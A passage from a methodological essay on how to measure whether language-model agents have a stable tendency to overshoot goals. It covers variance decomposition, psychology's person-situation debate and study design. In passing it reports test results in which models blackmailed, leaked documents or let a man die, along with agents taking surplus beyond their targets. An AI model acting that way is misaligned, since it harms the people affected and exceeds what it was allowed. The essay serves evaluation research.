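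*Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) makes the same point about people, criticising the common advice that a reliability above 0.80 or 0.90 makes a test precise enough for individuals. It argues for judging precision by the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between an observed score and the universe score. Nunnally calculated that at a reliability of 0.90, the standard error is √(1 − 0.90), or 0.32, times the standard deviation of the observed scores. An error that large can easily change a decision about someone near a pass mark.

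A claim about level therefore needs an interval narrow enough for its purpose. If a developer considers a surplus of up to 10% harmless, an average of 40% with an interval from 22% to 58% is precise enough to show a problem. The same interval would be too wide to show whether a new version had improved by 5 percentage points.

### Predicting one new case

More testing can make the estimate of a model's rank or level almost exact, but it can't make single cases predictable. Even if a researcher knew a model's universe score perfectly, each new case would still vary around it, with 1 − s of the total variance. With a share of 30%, knowing that score reduces the typical prediction error by only 16%, because √0.70 is 0.84. Halving the error would take a share of 75%.

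Information about the new case helps much more. The invented study has a total variance of 0.150 on a scale from 0 to 1. Depending on what a researcher already knows, these errors remain:

| What the researcher knows exactly | Remaining variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the average over all models, tasks and prompts | 0.150 | 0.39 |
| The model's average over all tasks and prompts | 0.130 | 0.36 |
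| The model's average on this task | 0.080 | 0.28 |
| The model's average on this task with this prompt | 0.050 | 0.22 |

To predict one important run, a company should test the model on that job with the prompt it plans to use. It can rely more on the model's average level of goal pursuit when planning thousands of varied runs, because differences between single runs largely average out.

### The dispute about human personality

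Psychologists spent decades on a similar question about people, namely whether they behave consistently enough across situations to be said to have personality traits. Walter Mischel's 1968 book intensified the dispute. Mischel (2009) recalls reading articles and dissertations whose disappointed investigators blamed their measures and their own efforts when personality tests failed to predict what people did. He writes that nobody questioned the theory behind the tests. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, reports the critics' central claim that correlations between personality and behaviour, or between behaviour in one situation and another, seldom exceed 0.30, or at most 0.40.

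Low correlations were already an old finding. *Integrative Science of the Person*, a later review by Mischel, describes work from the 1920s in which the psychologist Theodore Newcomb compared daily records of behaviour, such as how much of the time a person talked at meals, across situations. The average correlation was about 0.14.

A correlation of 0.30 between two situations is easy to underrate, because many readers square it and conclude that the person explains 9% of the behaviour. The person's share is 30%. Suppose the scores in each situation have a variance of 100, of which 30 comes from stable differences between people and 70 from sources that are unrelated in the two situations. Only the stable part is common to both, so the covariance is 30, and the correlation is:

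30 ÷ √(100 × 100) = 0.30

The 9% is instead the share of variance in one situation that a researcher can predict from a single score in the other. It is lower because a single score is a noisy measure of the person. Squaring the correlation between a questionnaire and behaviour is correct if the aim is to find how much of the behaviour the questionnaire predicts. The 30% also applies only to ranking people, since a correlation ignores differences between the average scores in the two situations.

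With a share of 30%, an average over about nine situations has a reliability of 0.80. With Newcomb's 0.14, the same reliability would require about 25 situations. Averaging behaviour over many situations was the main reply to Mischel. Mischel and Shoda's *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995) cites Seymour Epstein's papers of 1979 and 1980 for this strategy, which can produce very high correlations between averages even when single situations barely agree. In Diener and Larsen's *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, 42 people gave reports on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. Their single responses were rarely very consistent, but their average levels tended to be highly stable and consistent.

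In 2001, the psychologist William Fleeson described a trait as a distribution of momentary states. On this account, an extraverted person is sometimes quiet but has more outgoing moments than other people. *How Stable, Really?* summarises studies by Fleeson and Gallagher in which behaviour varied more within people than between them, yet a person's trait level still predicted both their overall pattern and their behaviour at randomly chosen moments. According to *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, differences between people account for 18% to 33% of the variance in momentary states of the five main personality traits. At those shares, an average needs about 8 to 18 independent moments to reach a reliability of 0.80.

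Some newer figures for people deserve less weight. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to estimate psychological profiles from posts by 1,667 Reddit users and attributed 26% to 28% of the variance to differences between people. This agrees with the earlier range, but the paper's two methods of extracting profiles had an average correlation of only 0.06 when measuring the same dimension. Measurement error could therefore make up much of the remaining variance, which the paper attributes mostly to context.

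The research on humans shows that a trait can be useful even when its share is well below half. But psychologists disagree about what a trait is, and their definitions lead to different conclusions about language models.

### A trait as an average level

The simplest answer is that a trait is a model's average level of goal pursuit compared with other models, which is the model's main effect in a variance decomposition. By this definition, a model tends to maximize if it goes further than others on average over many tasks and wordings. A ranking of models is a claim of this kind, and the stable order that Everitt and colleagues found in their block tasks supports it.

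An average across scenarios describes some models' behaviour well and others' badly. In the three harmful scenarios described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro did harm in 95%, 97% and 86% of runs, and its average of 93% is close to all three. Ministral 8B blackmailed in 18% of runs, leaked documents in 98% and let the man die in 16%. Its average is 44%, which isn't close to its rate in any of the scenarios.

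Mischel and Shoda compare averaging a person's behavior to climate statistics. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would give up on explaining or forecasting the weather. For agents, a model's average is a good summary when the variance component for the model is much larger than those for its interactions. Among the nine models in the harmful scenarios, the model component was about three times as large as the model–scenario interaction. Among the six that did harm, the interaction was slightly larger, so a single number per model leaves out much of what distinguishes them.

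### A trait as a pattern of responses

Mischel and Shoda argue that the characteristic way a person's behaviour varies across situations is part of personality, and that treating this variation as error discards useful information. Their evidence comes from a study by Shoda, Mischel and Wright (1994) of children aged 7 to 13 at a six-week summer camp. Observers followed each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded behaviour in five kinds of situation: a peer teased or provoked the child, a peer made a friendly approach, an adult warned the child, an adult punished the child, or an adult praised the child.

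The researchers standardised the scores within each situation, so that 0 meant the normal level for that situation, which removed any effect a situation had on all the children alike. They then divided the encounters into two sets, drew up a profile for each child from each set, and correlated each child's two profiles. If a trait were only an average level, the remaining variation would be noise and the correlations would average zero.

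The average correlations were 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly talk. One child was much more verbally aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than others when a peer made a friendly approach. Another was most aggressive after a friendly approach, but not especially aggressive after a warning. These if-then patterns were too stable to be pure noise, although the lower correlations are consistent with a lot of noise. When only the three unpleasant situations were compared, the correlation for whining fell to 0.08, which chance could explain.

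Agents can be compared in the same way. Relative to the average of the six models that did harm, Ministral 8B was 38 percentage points lower on blackmail, 19 points higher on leaking and 49 points lower on letting the man die. DeepSeek V4 Pro had nearly the opposite profile, with rates 43 points higher on blackmail, 25 points lower on leaking and 26 points higher on letting the man die. These profiles would barely change if the researchers repeated the same scenarios, because each rate is an average over 100 runs.

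Testing whether the profile applies to a kind of situation requires different scenarios of that kind, not repeats of the same one. Shoda and colleagues used different encounters of the same kind for their two profiles. For an agent, that would mean writing several new scenarios about leaking and several about blackmail, then checking whether Ministral 8B still leaks much more and blackmails less than other models. If the pattern disappears, it was specific to the original scenarios. The published rates can't be used for this test because they cover three scenarios, only one of each kind.

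A pattern in the scores counts as evidence of a trait only if it predicts scores in new situations of a kind specified in advance. Without this requirement, the definition would be too generous, because any set of scores forms some pattern, and a researcher could always find one afterwards and call it a trait.

To count as a trait, goal pursuit must also distinguish one model from another. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) separates a response that everyone has to a situation from one that depends on the person. If every model takes more when the prompt offers a bonus, the bonus explains the increase. A model shows its own pattern when it responds more strongly or more weakly than the others, or in the opposite direction. Harry and Feng tested whether simulated people reproduced the person-specific part of the response in real data and found a signal near zero for every system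 they tried.

### Behaviour that changes with the framing

A stricter view, that a behaviour is not a trait if it changes with the framing, would rule out most human traits. Mischel and Shoda note that people are more cheerful at parties than at funerals, and few would conclude that nobody has a cheerful disposition. The argument for the strict view is that the prompt controls any behaviour that changes with the framing. On this view, GPT-4.1 had no tendency to blackmail, because its blackmail rate fell from 91% to 9% when the instructions included a safety rule. The view does guard against mistaking the effect of an artificial prompt for a model's character.

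The view also treats reframings and rewordings alike. A model that stops blackmailing when given a safety rule is following its instructions, and it would be more worrying if it ignored the rule. The claim "GPT-4.1 often blackmails in this scenario unless a rule forbids it" can be just as stable as a claim without a condition. DeepSeek Chat blackmailed in 72% of runs without the rule and 74% with it, so a claim about that model doesn't need the condition.

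Rewordings are different because they don't change the request. If rewording has a large effect on goal pursuit, that is good evidence against a general claim about the agent, and the strict view is right that we should reject the claim. A difference of a few units would hardly matter.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *PTCBENCH* why the size of a change matters. They gave language models a personality questionnaire with scores of up to 60 per trait. Scores were almost identical across five neutral repeats. When the prompt described a location such as a bar or a workplace, GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points. When the same model ran in AutoGen, a software framework for agents, the score fell by nearly 20 points in several locations. Under the strict view, neither case would count as evidence of a trait, even though one drop is about ten times the other.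 The contrast also suggests that the surrounding software affected the answers more than the model did.

The test is limited evidence of how models act, because the scores are self-descriptions. The prompts also told the models to take the context into account, so some change was the correct response, and the models are no longer current. Still, the results show that a model's answers can shift widely with context even if they stay steady when the same prompt is repeated.

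The same tendency can also lead to different responses in different situations, as the psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) build on this idea in *From Representations to Behaviors*, giving the example of an agreeable person who offers comfort in one situation and a compromise in another. They looked for a counterpart to such tendencies inside a small language model with 8 billion parameters. Using 500 pairs of contrasting reactions per trait, they searched for internal features that were active mainly for one side of each pair. The feature for conscientiousness was active for 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the careless ones. After paraphrasing, the counts were 349 and 20, but for neuroticism the gap between the counts shrank from 274 to 151.

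When Zhang and colleagues strengthened or weakened the chosen features, the model's choices shifted in the expected direction across a separate set of situations. This suggests that one internal feature can influence many outwardly different responses. If researchers found such a feature for maximizing, it could link overshooting in one task with rule-breaking in another. But shifting a model's choices this way doesn't establish that the unmodified model has a stable level of any trait. The experiment also covered only one small model and did not include goal pursuit.

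### If every model maximizes equally

The strongest objection to using the model's share is that it measures only differences between models. Suppose every model takes exactly 40% of the available surplus on average. The model's variance component is then zero, and so are its share, its generalizability coefficient and its dependability coefficient. Under any threshold based on these figures, goal pursuit would not count as a trait of any model, even though all of them regularly exceed their targets.

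The objection is realistic because developers use similar training methods, which can give their models similar habits. In the harmful scenarios, five Claude and GPT models shared a low rate instead of a high one, almost never blackmailing under any instruction. The model's share among those five is practically zero, but the claim that each one rarely blackmails in that scenario is better supported than most claims about agents. These results don't show whether the same is true in situations that look less like tests.

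The objection is correct, so a claim about one model needs a criterion that does not depend on other models. It is reasonable to say "this model tends to maximize" if its average over the stated tasks and wordings is clearly above a level that would matter, and if the behaviour also appears under most individual tasks and wordings. The second condition ensures that the average doesn't come from a few extreme combinations of task and wording.

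The invented study can illustrate both conditions. Take a model that averages 0.40 of the surplus, and suppose that anything above 0.10 would matter. The design with 200 runs gives an interval from 0.22 to 0.58, which lies entirely above 0.10. For the spread, a prompt's effect on one model combines its effect on all models with its effect on this one, so the variance between wordings is:

0.005 + 0.010 = 0.015

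This model's average over tasks is 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across wordings. If the effects follow a normal distribution, 95% of wordings give an average between 0.16 and 0.64, and almost all give one above 0.10. Averages for single combinations of task and wording vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.28, and about 86% of them exceed 0.10. These figures don't depend on the model's variance component, so they would be the same if every other model also averaged 0.40.

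A model that takes 80% of the surplus under half of the wordings and nothing under the other half also averages 0.40, but the general claim would be misleading. An accurate description would name the wordings that lead it to overshoot. If the two halves permit different things, the researcher should report them separately.

The number of wordings and tasks in which a behaviour must appear before it counts as a trait depends on its consequences. If a model takes surplus in 86% of combinations of wording and task, that is enough to call the behaviour usual. For a dangerous act such as disabling a safety control, 5% of combinations would be alarming, but "sometimes does this" would be more accurate than "tends to do this".

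A high level alone doesn't show that the model is responsible, since the task may make overshooting hard to avoid. In a simulation with random fluctuations, even a well-designed controller sometimes ends above its target. The models can be compared with a simple program that stops as soon as it reaches the target. If the program also takes 40% of the surplus, the task explains the result, but if it takes almost none, the models kept going when they could have stopped.

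Adding such a program to the comparison would also restore the missing variance. With five models at 0.40 and the program at 0, the variance between the six systems' averages is about 0.027, compared with zero among the models alone. The tendency then shows up as a difference between language models and a system that stops. For a developer, this means that switching from one of these models to another won't help, but changing how they are trained or controlled might.

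## How should a study of goal pursuit be designed and analysed?

To separate a model's tendency from the effects of a test, researchers have to vary the model, task and wording within one study and run each combination more than once. A workable design has 12 models, 12 tasks, 6 wordings and 5 runs of every combination, which makes 4,320 runs. Repeating these under three framings, which differ in what the agent is told it may take, makes 12,960. If a run lasts 100 steps, that is about 1.3 million calls to a model, so researchers need a good reason for the number of models, tasks, wordings, runs and framings they choose.

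### Building the grid

Every task needs a stated target, a known surplus beyond it and a way for the agent to finish at any time. For example, an agent might have to gather 100 units of ore, find 20 faulty records or reserve 8 hours of computing time. The score is the share of the available surplus that the agent takes, from 0 to 1. Software can count this, so no language model has to judge the runs. Each run should allow at least 100 steps, because one runaway in *BioBlue* began only at step 67. Broader claims also need a wider variety of tasks.

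The invented components from the surplus-taking example show what this grid achieves. Within one framing, each model's average covers 12 tasks, 6 wordings and 360 runs, so the relative error is:

0.020/12 + 0.010/6 + 0.010/72 + 0.050/360 = 0.0017 + 0.0017 + 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0036

The generalizability coefficient is 0.020 ÷ 0.0236 = 0.85, and the dependability coefficient is 0.74. The design has twice as many tasks as wordings because the model–task component is twice the model–wording component, so the two now add equal amounts of error.

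A single run per cell would already give a coefficient of 0.83, so using five hardly improves the ranking. The purpose of the repeated runs is to measure chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a study's noise floor can't be calculated from one run per cell.

A pilot study can show whether five runs are enough. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, gives this rule:

runs per cell = 4 × run variance ÷ variance between cells

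With that many runs, the variance between cells is four times the chance variance left in each cell's average, which gives a reliability of 0.80. With the invented components, the number needed is 4 × 0.050 ÷ 0.100 = 2 runs. A yes-or-no score needs many more. The earlier example, with a variance of 0.04 between cells and 0.21 within them, needs 21 runs.

Żatuchin's own data show why no fixed number of runs suits every study. Five runs gave a coefficient of 0.96 across 250 different questions, but only 0.27 (interval 0.00 to 0.52) across five versions of one question. The data concern brand recommendations, and his company sells a product that uses the method. He withdrew an earlier set of fixed run counts after finding that they came from synthetic data.

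The order of the runs matters too. Żatuchin warns that providers can change their batching or safety layers without announcing a new version. If a researcher tested one model in June and the next in July, such a change could look like a difference between models. It is safer to run every cell once in random order before starting the second round, and so on, and to compare early runs with late ones.

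### Checking that the wordings mean the same

In a crossed design, the same six wordings have to fit all 12 tasks, so they need blanks for the quantity and the item. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines*, by Solomon Messing, defines two prompts as equivalent if they share the task instruction, output format and mode of reasoning, and differ only in word choice and sentence structure.

One of the five prompt variants in Messing's own MMLU test broke the rule by leaving out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses came back incomplete. He excluded that variant. Counting the incomplete responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance of the average score to 70%.

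For goal pursuit, the wordings must also give the same permissions. Researchers can check this by showing each wording to people who have not seen the others and asking them:

- How many units should the agent have at the end?
- May it take more?
- When is the job finished?

A wording passes if its readers answer the same way as readers of the original. Researchers should also run this check on a few deliberate reframings, such as "at least 100 units", to confirm that it detects them. Small panels can miss differences. If one reader in ten would take a wording as permission to continue, a panel of 20 would include no such reader 12% of the time, and a panel of 40 about 1.5% of the time.

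The check has to come before the main runs, because dropping a wording when its scores look odd removes the instability that the study should measure. Messing also warns that paraphrases from a language model may be more alike than ones people would write independently. If so, the prompt component is a lower limit, so it helps to have several people write the wordings and to keep the original as one of the six.

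### Separating intensity from ability

An agent may take too much because it fails to detect that it has passed the target. Researchers can check this by testing each model on each part of the task separately: reading the current level, adding up what it has collected, recognising that it has met the target, and giving the stop command. The test questions should use records from real runs, taken at the steps where the agent should have stopped, because a model that can add up five entries may fail with fifty.

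The results can be used to predict how far a model would overshoot if it tried its best to stop. Suppose an agent collects two units per step and, after each step from the target onwards, has a probability q of failing to notice that it should stop. On average it takes q ÷ (1 − q) extra steps. An agent with q at 10% would take 0.11 extra steps and collect about 0.2 extra units, while one with q at 90% would take 9 extra steps and collect 18 extra units. If both agents finish 20 units above the target, inability to notice explains almost none of the first agent's surplus and most of the second's.

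This follows the same logic as the simulated towers of Everitt and colleagues, and assumes that each failure to notice is independent of the last. A model that copies its own earlier miscount would overshoot by more, so the separate tests should include histories that already contain a mistake.

It is better to report the raw surplus next to the amount that inability predicts than to include ability as a variable in the main analysis and compare models "at equal ability". Including ability is risky because newer models may be both more able and more restrained, and 12 models are too few to tell which of the two accounts for a lower surplus. A model that rarely reaches the target also needs a separate figure, because its surplus of zero would otherwise look like restraint.

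### Random and fixed facets

Tasks and wordings are random facets in this design. The three framings are fixed because the researcher wants to know about these three messages in particular. The researcher might tell the agent that it should stop at the target in one framing, that it may take more if it likes in another, and that taking more would leave others short in the third.

Song, Lee and Jiao made a similar division in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025). They treated writing tasks and raters as random and the two types of task as fixed, then estimated variance components separately for each type. They also estimated covariances, which show how much scores on the two types vary together.

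The same analysis would suit goal pursuit. Estimating separate variance components for each framing would show whether models differ more when they may take the surplus than when they should leave it. The covariance between framings would show whether the models that take the most with permission also take the most without it. Pooling all 12,960 runs and treating framing as a random effect would hide both patterns.

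### Why models are an awkward sample

Researchers disagree about whether to treat models as fixed or random effects. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras treats them as random, while Żatuchin and Messing treat them as fixed. Treating them as fixed limits the result to the 12 models tested, while treating them as random extends it to other models, but only as far as the 12 resemble a random sample of them.

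Twelve is a small sample for estimating a variance. When the error in each model's average is small and the models' universe scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the model component runs from

(n − 1) × estimate ÷ upper χ² value to (n − 1) × estimate ÷ lower χ² value

where n is the number of models and the χ² values come from a standard table. For 12 models they are 21.9 and 3.8, which gives 11 ÷ 21.9 = 0.5 and 11 ÷ 3.8 = 2.9. The same calculation gives approximate intervals for other parts of the design:

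| Component | Deviations free to vary | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with 5 models | 4 | 0.4 to 8.3 |
| Model, with 12 models | 11 | 0.5 to 2.9 |
| Model, with 30 models | 29 | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| Wording, with 6 wordings | 5 | 0.4 to 6.0 |
| Model–wording, 12 × 6 | 55 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Model–task, 12 × 12 | 121 | 0.8 to 1.3 |

If the estimated model component is 0.020 and the other components are held at a total of 0.130, the model's share is 13%. The interval for that share is about 7% to 31% with 12 models and about 5% to 56% with 5 models. More runs would not narrow either interval. A null simulation like Hung's should use the same number of models as the study, because the number of models determines how well the analysis can separate the components.

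The interactions are much easier to estimate, because each pairing of a model with a task or wording adds information. A study with six wordings can reveal little about how much wordings differ in general, but if it tests them on 12 models, it can show fairly well whether wordings affect models differently.

Models are also related to one another. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 leading language models rate the teaching in transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with those of expert human raters, which the researchers attribute to shared pretraining. A sample of 12 models that learned from much the same text therefore contains fewer than 12 independent draws. In the extreme case where the models come from four families and the members of each family behave identically, the effective sample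 size is four, and the interval runs from 0.3 to 13.9 times the estimate.

With two models from each of six developers, a researcher could estimate variation between developers separately from variation between models of the same developer. Models from the same developer can differ, as the drop in blackmail from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 showed. *AI Cartography* (2026) takes a related approach to benchmark scores, with separate random effects for a model's architecture and its contributor.

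Developers also replace their models often, so the estimate describes a changing population. Researchers can reduce the problem by adding each new model to the study with the same tasks, wordings and software. They should also keep old versions in the study while they are available, because repeating some of their runs would show whether the test conditions have changed.

Differences between particular models are easier to pin down than the variance of all models. In the data of *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the interval for the smallest detectable difference between two systems was about 7% either side of the estimate, while the interval for the variance between systems exceeded 100% of it. The paper therefore uses the detectable difference as its main result. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) likewise recommends reporting intervals for the differences between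 systems. In the 12-model design, the margin of error for a difference is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.0036) = 0.17

Two models that take 30% and 50% of the surplus would therefore differ clearly, but two that take 30% and 40% would not.

### Rates near 0% and 100%

When a score only records whether an agent went past its target, its run variance shrinks as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. The possible size of an effect can also be limited near these extremes. A warning can lower a rate of 60% by 30 points, but it can't do the same to a rate of 5%. This difference may look like an interaction even if the warning works equally well in both cases.

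A logistic mixed model handles this by using log-odds. For a rate p, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), which is 0 at 50%, about −4.6 at 1% and about 4.6 at 99%. The mixed model adds the effects of the language model, task, wording and their interactions on this scale, converts the sum back into a rate, and treats each run as a random yes or no at that rate.

The change of scale can alter the shares. Suppose two models exceed their targets at these rates:

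| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 45% |
| Model B | 11% | 55% |

In percentage points, model B is 10 points higher on both tasks, so there is no interaction. In log-odds, the gap is 2.5 on task 1 and 0.4 on task 2, because going from 1% to 11% multiplies the odds by about 12 and going from 45% to 55% by only 1.5. The variance among the four rates splits as follows:

| Source | Share in probabilities | Share in log-odds |
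|---|---|---|
| Model | 5% | 15% |
| Task | 95% | 78% |
| Model–task interaction | 0% | 8% |

Both columns are valid. The probability scale is useful to a company that wants to know how many extra runs will overshoot, and the log-odds scale is useful for comparing relative changes when some rates are very low.

Chance also needs a different treatment. Analysts often give it a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, on the log-odds scale. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the choice of model accounted for 36% of the variance in one kind of hallucination (1.86 ÷ 5.15). The remaining 3.29 is this constant, so the total has no separate component for questions or prompts. The study covered six models, and the paper calls its estimates indicative rather than precise.

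In Messing's safety data, judges rated 94% of responses safe. The interaction between response and judge had the largest share, and analysing the same data in log-odds instead of probabilities raised it from 44% to 87%.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends mixed models of this kind for benchmarks, partly because they also estimate each item's difficulty. NIST, the US standards institute that published it, describes results for 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, where the method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

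If a language model never exceeds its target in 360 runs, its log-odds estimated from those runs alone would be minus infinity. A mixed model can give a finite estimate, but that estimate depends heavily on the other language models and on the assumed distribution. An exact upper limit on the rate is more informative. Zero cases in 360 independent runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8%, or higher if the behaviour is concentrated in a few untested tasks.

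### Unequal variance and missing runs

Chance and the choice of task can affect some models more than others, although the usual analysis assumes the effects are equal. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimates them separately for five models. The variance between test scenarios was 1.530 for Qwen and 0.393 for Claude, so measuring Qwen's average as precisely as Claude's would take about four times as many scenarios. Variance between repeated answers ranged from 0.266 for Qwen to zero for Gemini and Claude. The zeros replace negative estimates, and the paper interprets them as negligible variation, not as proof that there was none. Claude and Gemini also had higher average scores, so they may have varied less because their scores were closer to the top of the scale.

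Researchers should calculate each model's interval from its own results, because a single pooled variance would make the interval too narrow for an erratic agent and too wide for a steady one. They can repeatedly draw 12 tasks and 6 wordings at random from those in the study, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the model's average each time. Drawing individual runs instead would ignore the uncertainty about tasks and wordings. With only six wordings, the intervals will still be slightly too narrow.

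Researchers should decide how to count refusals before the study begins. An agent is most likely to refuse when a task looks harmful or tempting, so the remaining runs are not a random subset. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 runs and exceeds its target in 30 of the other 60. Its rate is 50% of completed runs and 30% of all runs. The 30% is the right figure for what the agent did. Had it not refused, it might have exceeded the target in none of those 40 runs or in all of them, so its rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 70%.

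Some statistical methods can fit a grid with gaps. Gringras used one of them, restricted maximum likelihood, on the 92 of his 96 cells that had valid data, which kept a sixth model in the analysis. This method assumes that, given the observed scores, whether a score is missing doesn't depend on its value, and refusals may violate that assumption. Researchers can repeat runs that failed for technical reasons, such as a lost connection, if they do so in the same way for every model, but they should never repeat a refusal until the agent complies.

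### Where a larger budget helps

Messing shows how variance components can guide spending. In the April 2026 version of his paper, he took 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and collected 141 responses from four language models. Three other models judged whether each response was safe, 8 times for each combination of 5 judging-prompt wordings and 3 temperatures. The 50,760 judging calls cost about $12.

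The interaction between response and judge was the largest component, at 43.9% of the variance. The judges disagreed mostly about which responses were safe, not about the overall rate. Chance accounted for about 28%, differences between responses for about 18%, and the wording of the judging prompt for less than 5%.

Messing then used a decision study to compare 360 designs. Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much. Nine independent measurements would have cut it by 67%, but these all used the same 141 responses. The full design cost 120 times as much as the simplest one and reduced the error by only another 3%.

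He also tested three language models on 200 MMLU questions with 5 prompts, 3 temperatures and 8 repeats. The variance of single answers split as follows:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Question, including its subject category | 49.6% |
| Model–question | 20.6% |
| Runs | 19.8% |
| Question–prompt | 7.6% |
| Model–prompt | 1.5% |
| Model | 0.5% |
| Prompt | 0.5% |

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat v3.1 had similar average scores but got different questions right, so almost all the variation involving the model comes from the interaction between model and question. Messing treated the models as fixed, so the 0.5% applies only to these three.

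In simulations with equal budgets, adding questions first and then prompts gave half the error of a standard evaluation with one prompt. Asking each question three times with the same prompt wasted two thirds of the calls. Evaluations with one prompt stopped improving once they had used all 200 questions, while averaging over several prompts continued to help.

A small pilot can provide most of this information. In a separate test on political ideology, Messing used a subset with 30 items and 3 wordings to project the error of a full study. The projection was within 6% for one scoring method and 25.5% too low for the other, but the main sources of error were ranked correctly in both cases. Projections were less accurate when they were transferred between models. In his simulations, projections for a noisier model based on a low-noise model's error components were off by 55–59%, and the reverse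 were off by 127–154%. The recommended improvement was still right about nine times out of ten.

For agents, the main addition to Messing's list is the scaffold. A revised version of his paper reanalyses 22,198 trials of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six scaffolds. The interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The leaderboard's intervals, which reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing allowed for variation between tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16. The 12-model design uses one scaffold, so its results apply to models in that scaffold. Running a few of the models in a second scaffold would show how much the results depend on that choice.

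### Saving runs by borrowing strength

A study with many wordings does not have to test every wording on every task. PromptEval, a method by Polo and colleagues, estimates the missing results using the formula described earlier, which is based on prompt quality and question difficulty.

Suppose two prompts each get three of five questions right, but the first was tested on questions that most other prompts get right and the second on questions that most get wrong. The second prompt is probably better. PromptEval can detect this because results from the other prompts show how hard each question is. Statisticians call this use of data from one part of the grid to improve estimates in another "borrowing strength".

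The estimated score for a prompt combines what researchers observed with what the formula predicts. If a prompt gets 80% of 5 tested questions right and the formula predicts 70% for the other 95, the estimate is:

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.705

PromptEval chooses combinations systematically because random selection would leave some prompts with very few results. At each step, it picks a prompt with the fewest results so far and pairs it with one of the least-used questions not yet tried with that prompt. When data are scarce, the formula can also use known features of the prompts and questions, so that results for one prompt help estimate results for similar ones. Fitting the formula takes a few seconds on a laptop.

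In a goal-pursuit study, tasks would take the place of questions, with a separate fit for each language model. The grid of 12 tasks and 6 wordings is too small to save much. But the same 360 runs per model could cover 60 wordings, each on 6 of the 12 tasks, with one run per pair. If every task appears equally often, the relative error with the invented components is:

0.020/12 + 0.010/60 + 0.010/360 + 0.050/360 = 0.0020

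The coefficient rises from 0.85 to 0.91, but someone has to write and check 60 wordings, and the study can no longer measure chance separately. PromptEval's formula also leaves out interactions between task and wording, which a study of traits should measure. It makes sense to run the full grid first and use sparse sampling later, when new models arrive and the size of the interactions is known.

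### What a paper should report

- The exact text of every prompt and framing, and how readers understood each wording.
- Model versions, test dates, scaffold, temperature and step limit.
- The number of models, developers, tasks, wordings and runs, and which facets are random or fixed.
- Every variance component with its interval, its scale and the total behind each share, including any negative estimate set to zero.
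- The formula for each reliability coefficient.
- Each model's level, and the differences between models, with intervals that allow for new tasks and wordings.
- How often each model reached the target, and how much surplus its measured ability predicts.
- Refusals, technical failures and exclusions for each model.
- The score of every run, so that others can recalculate the shares.
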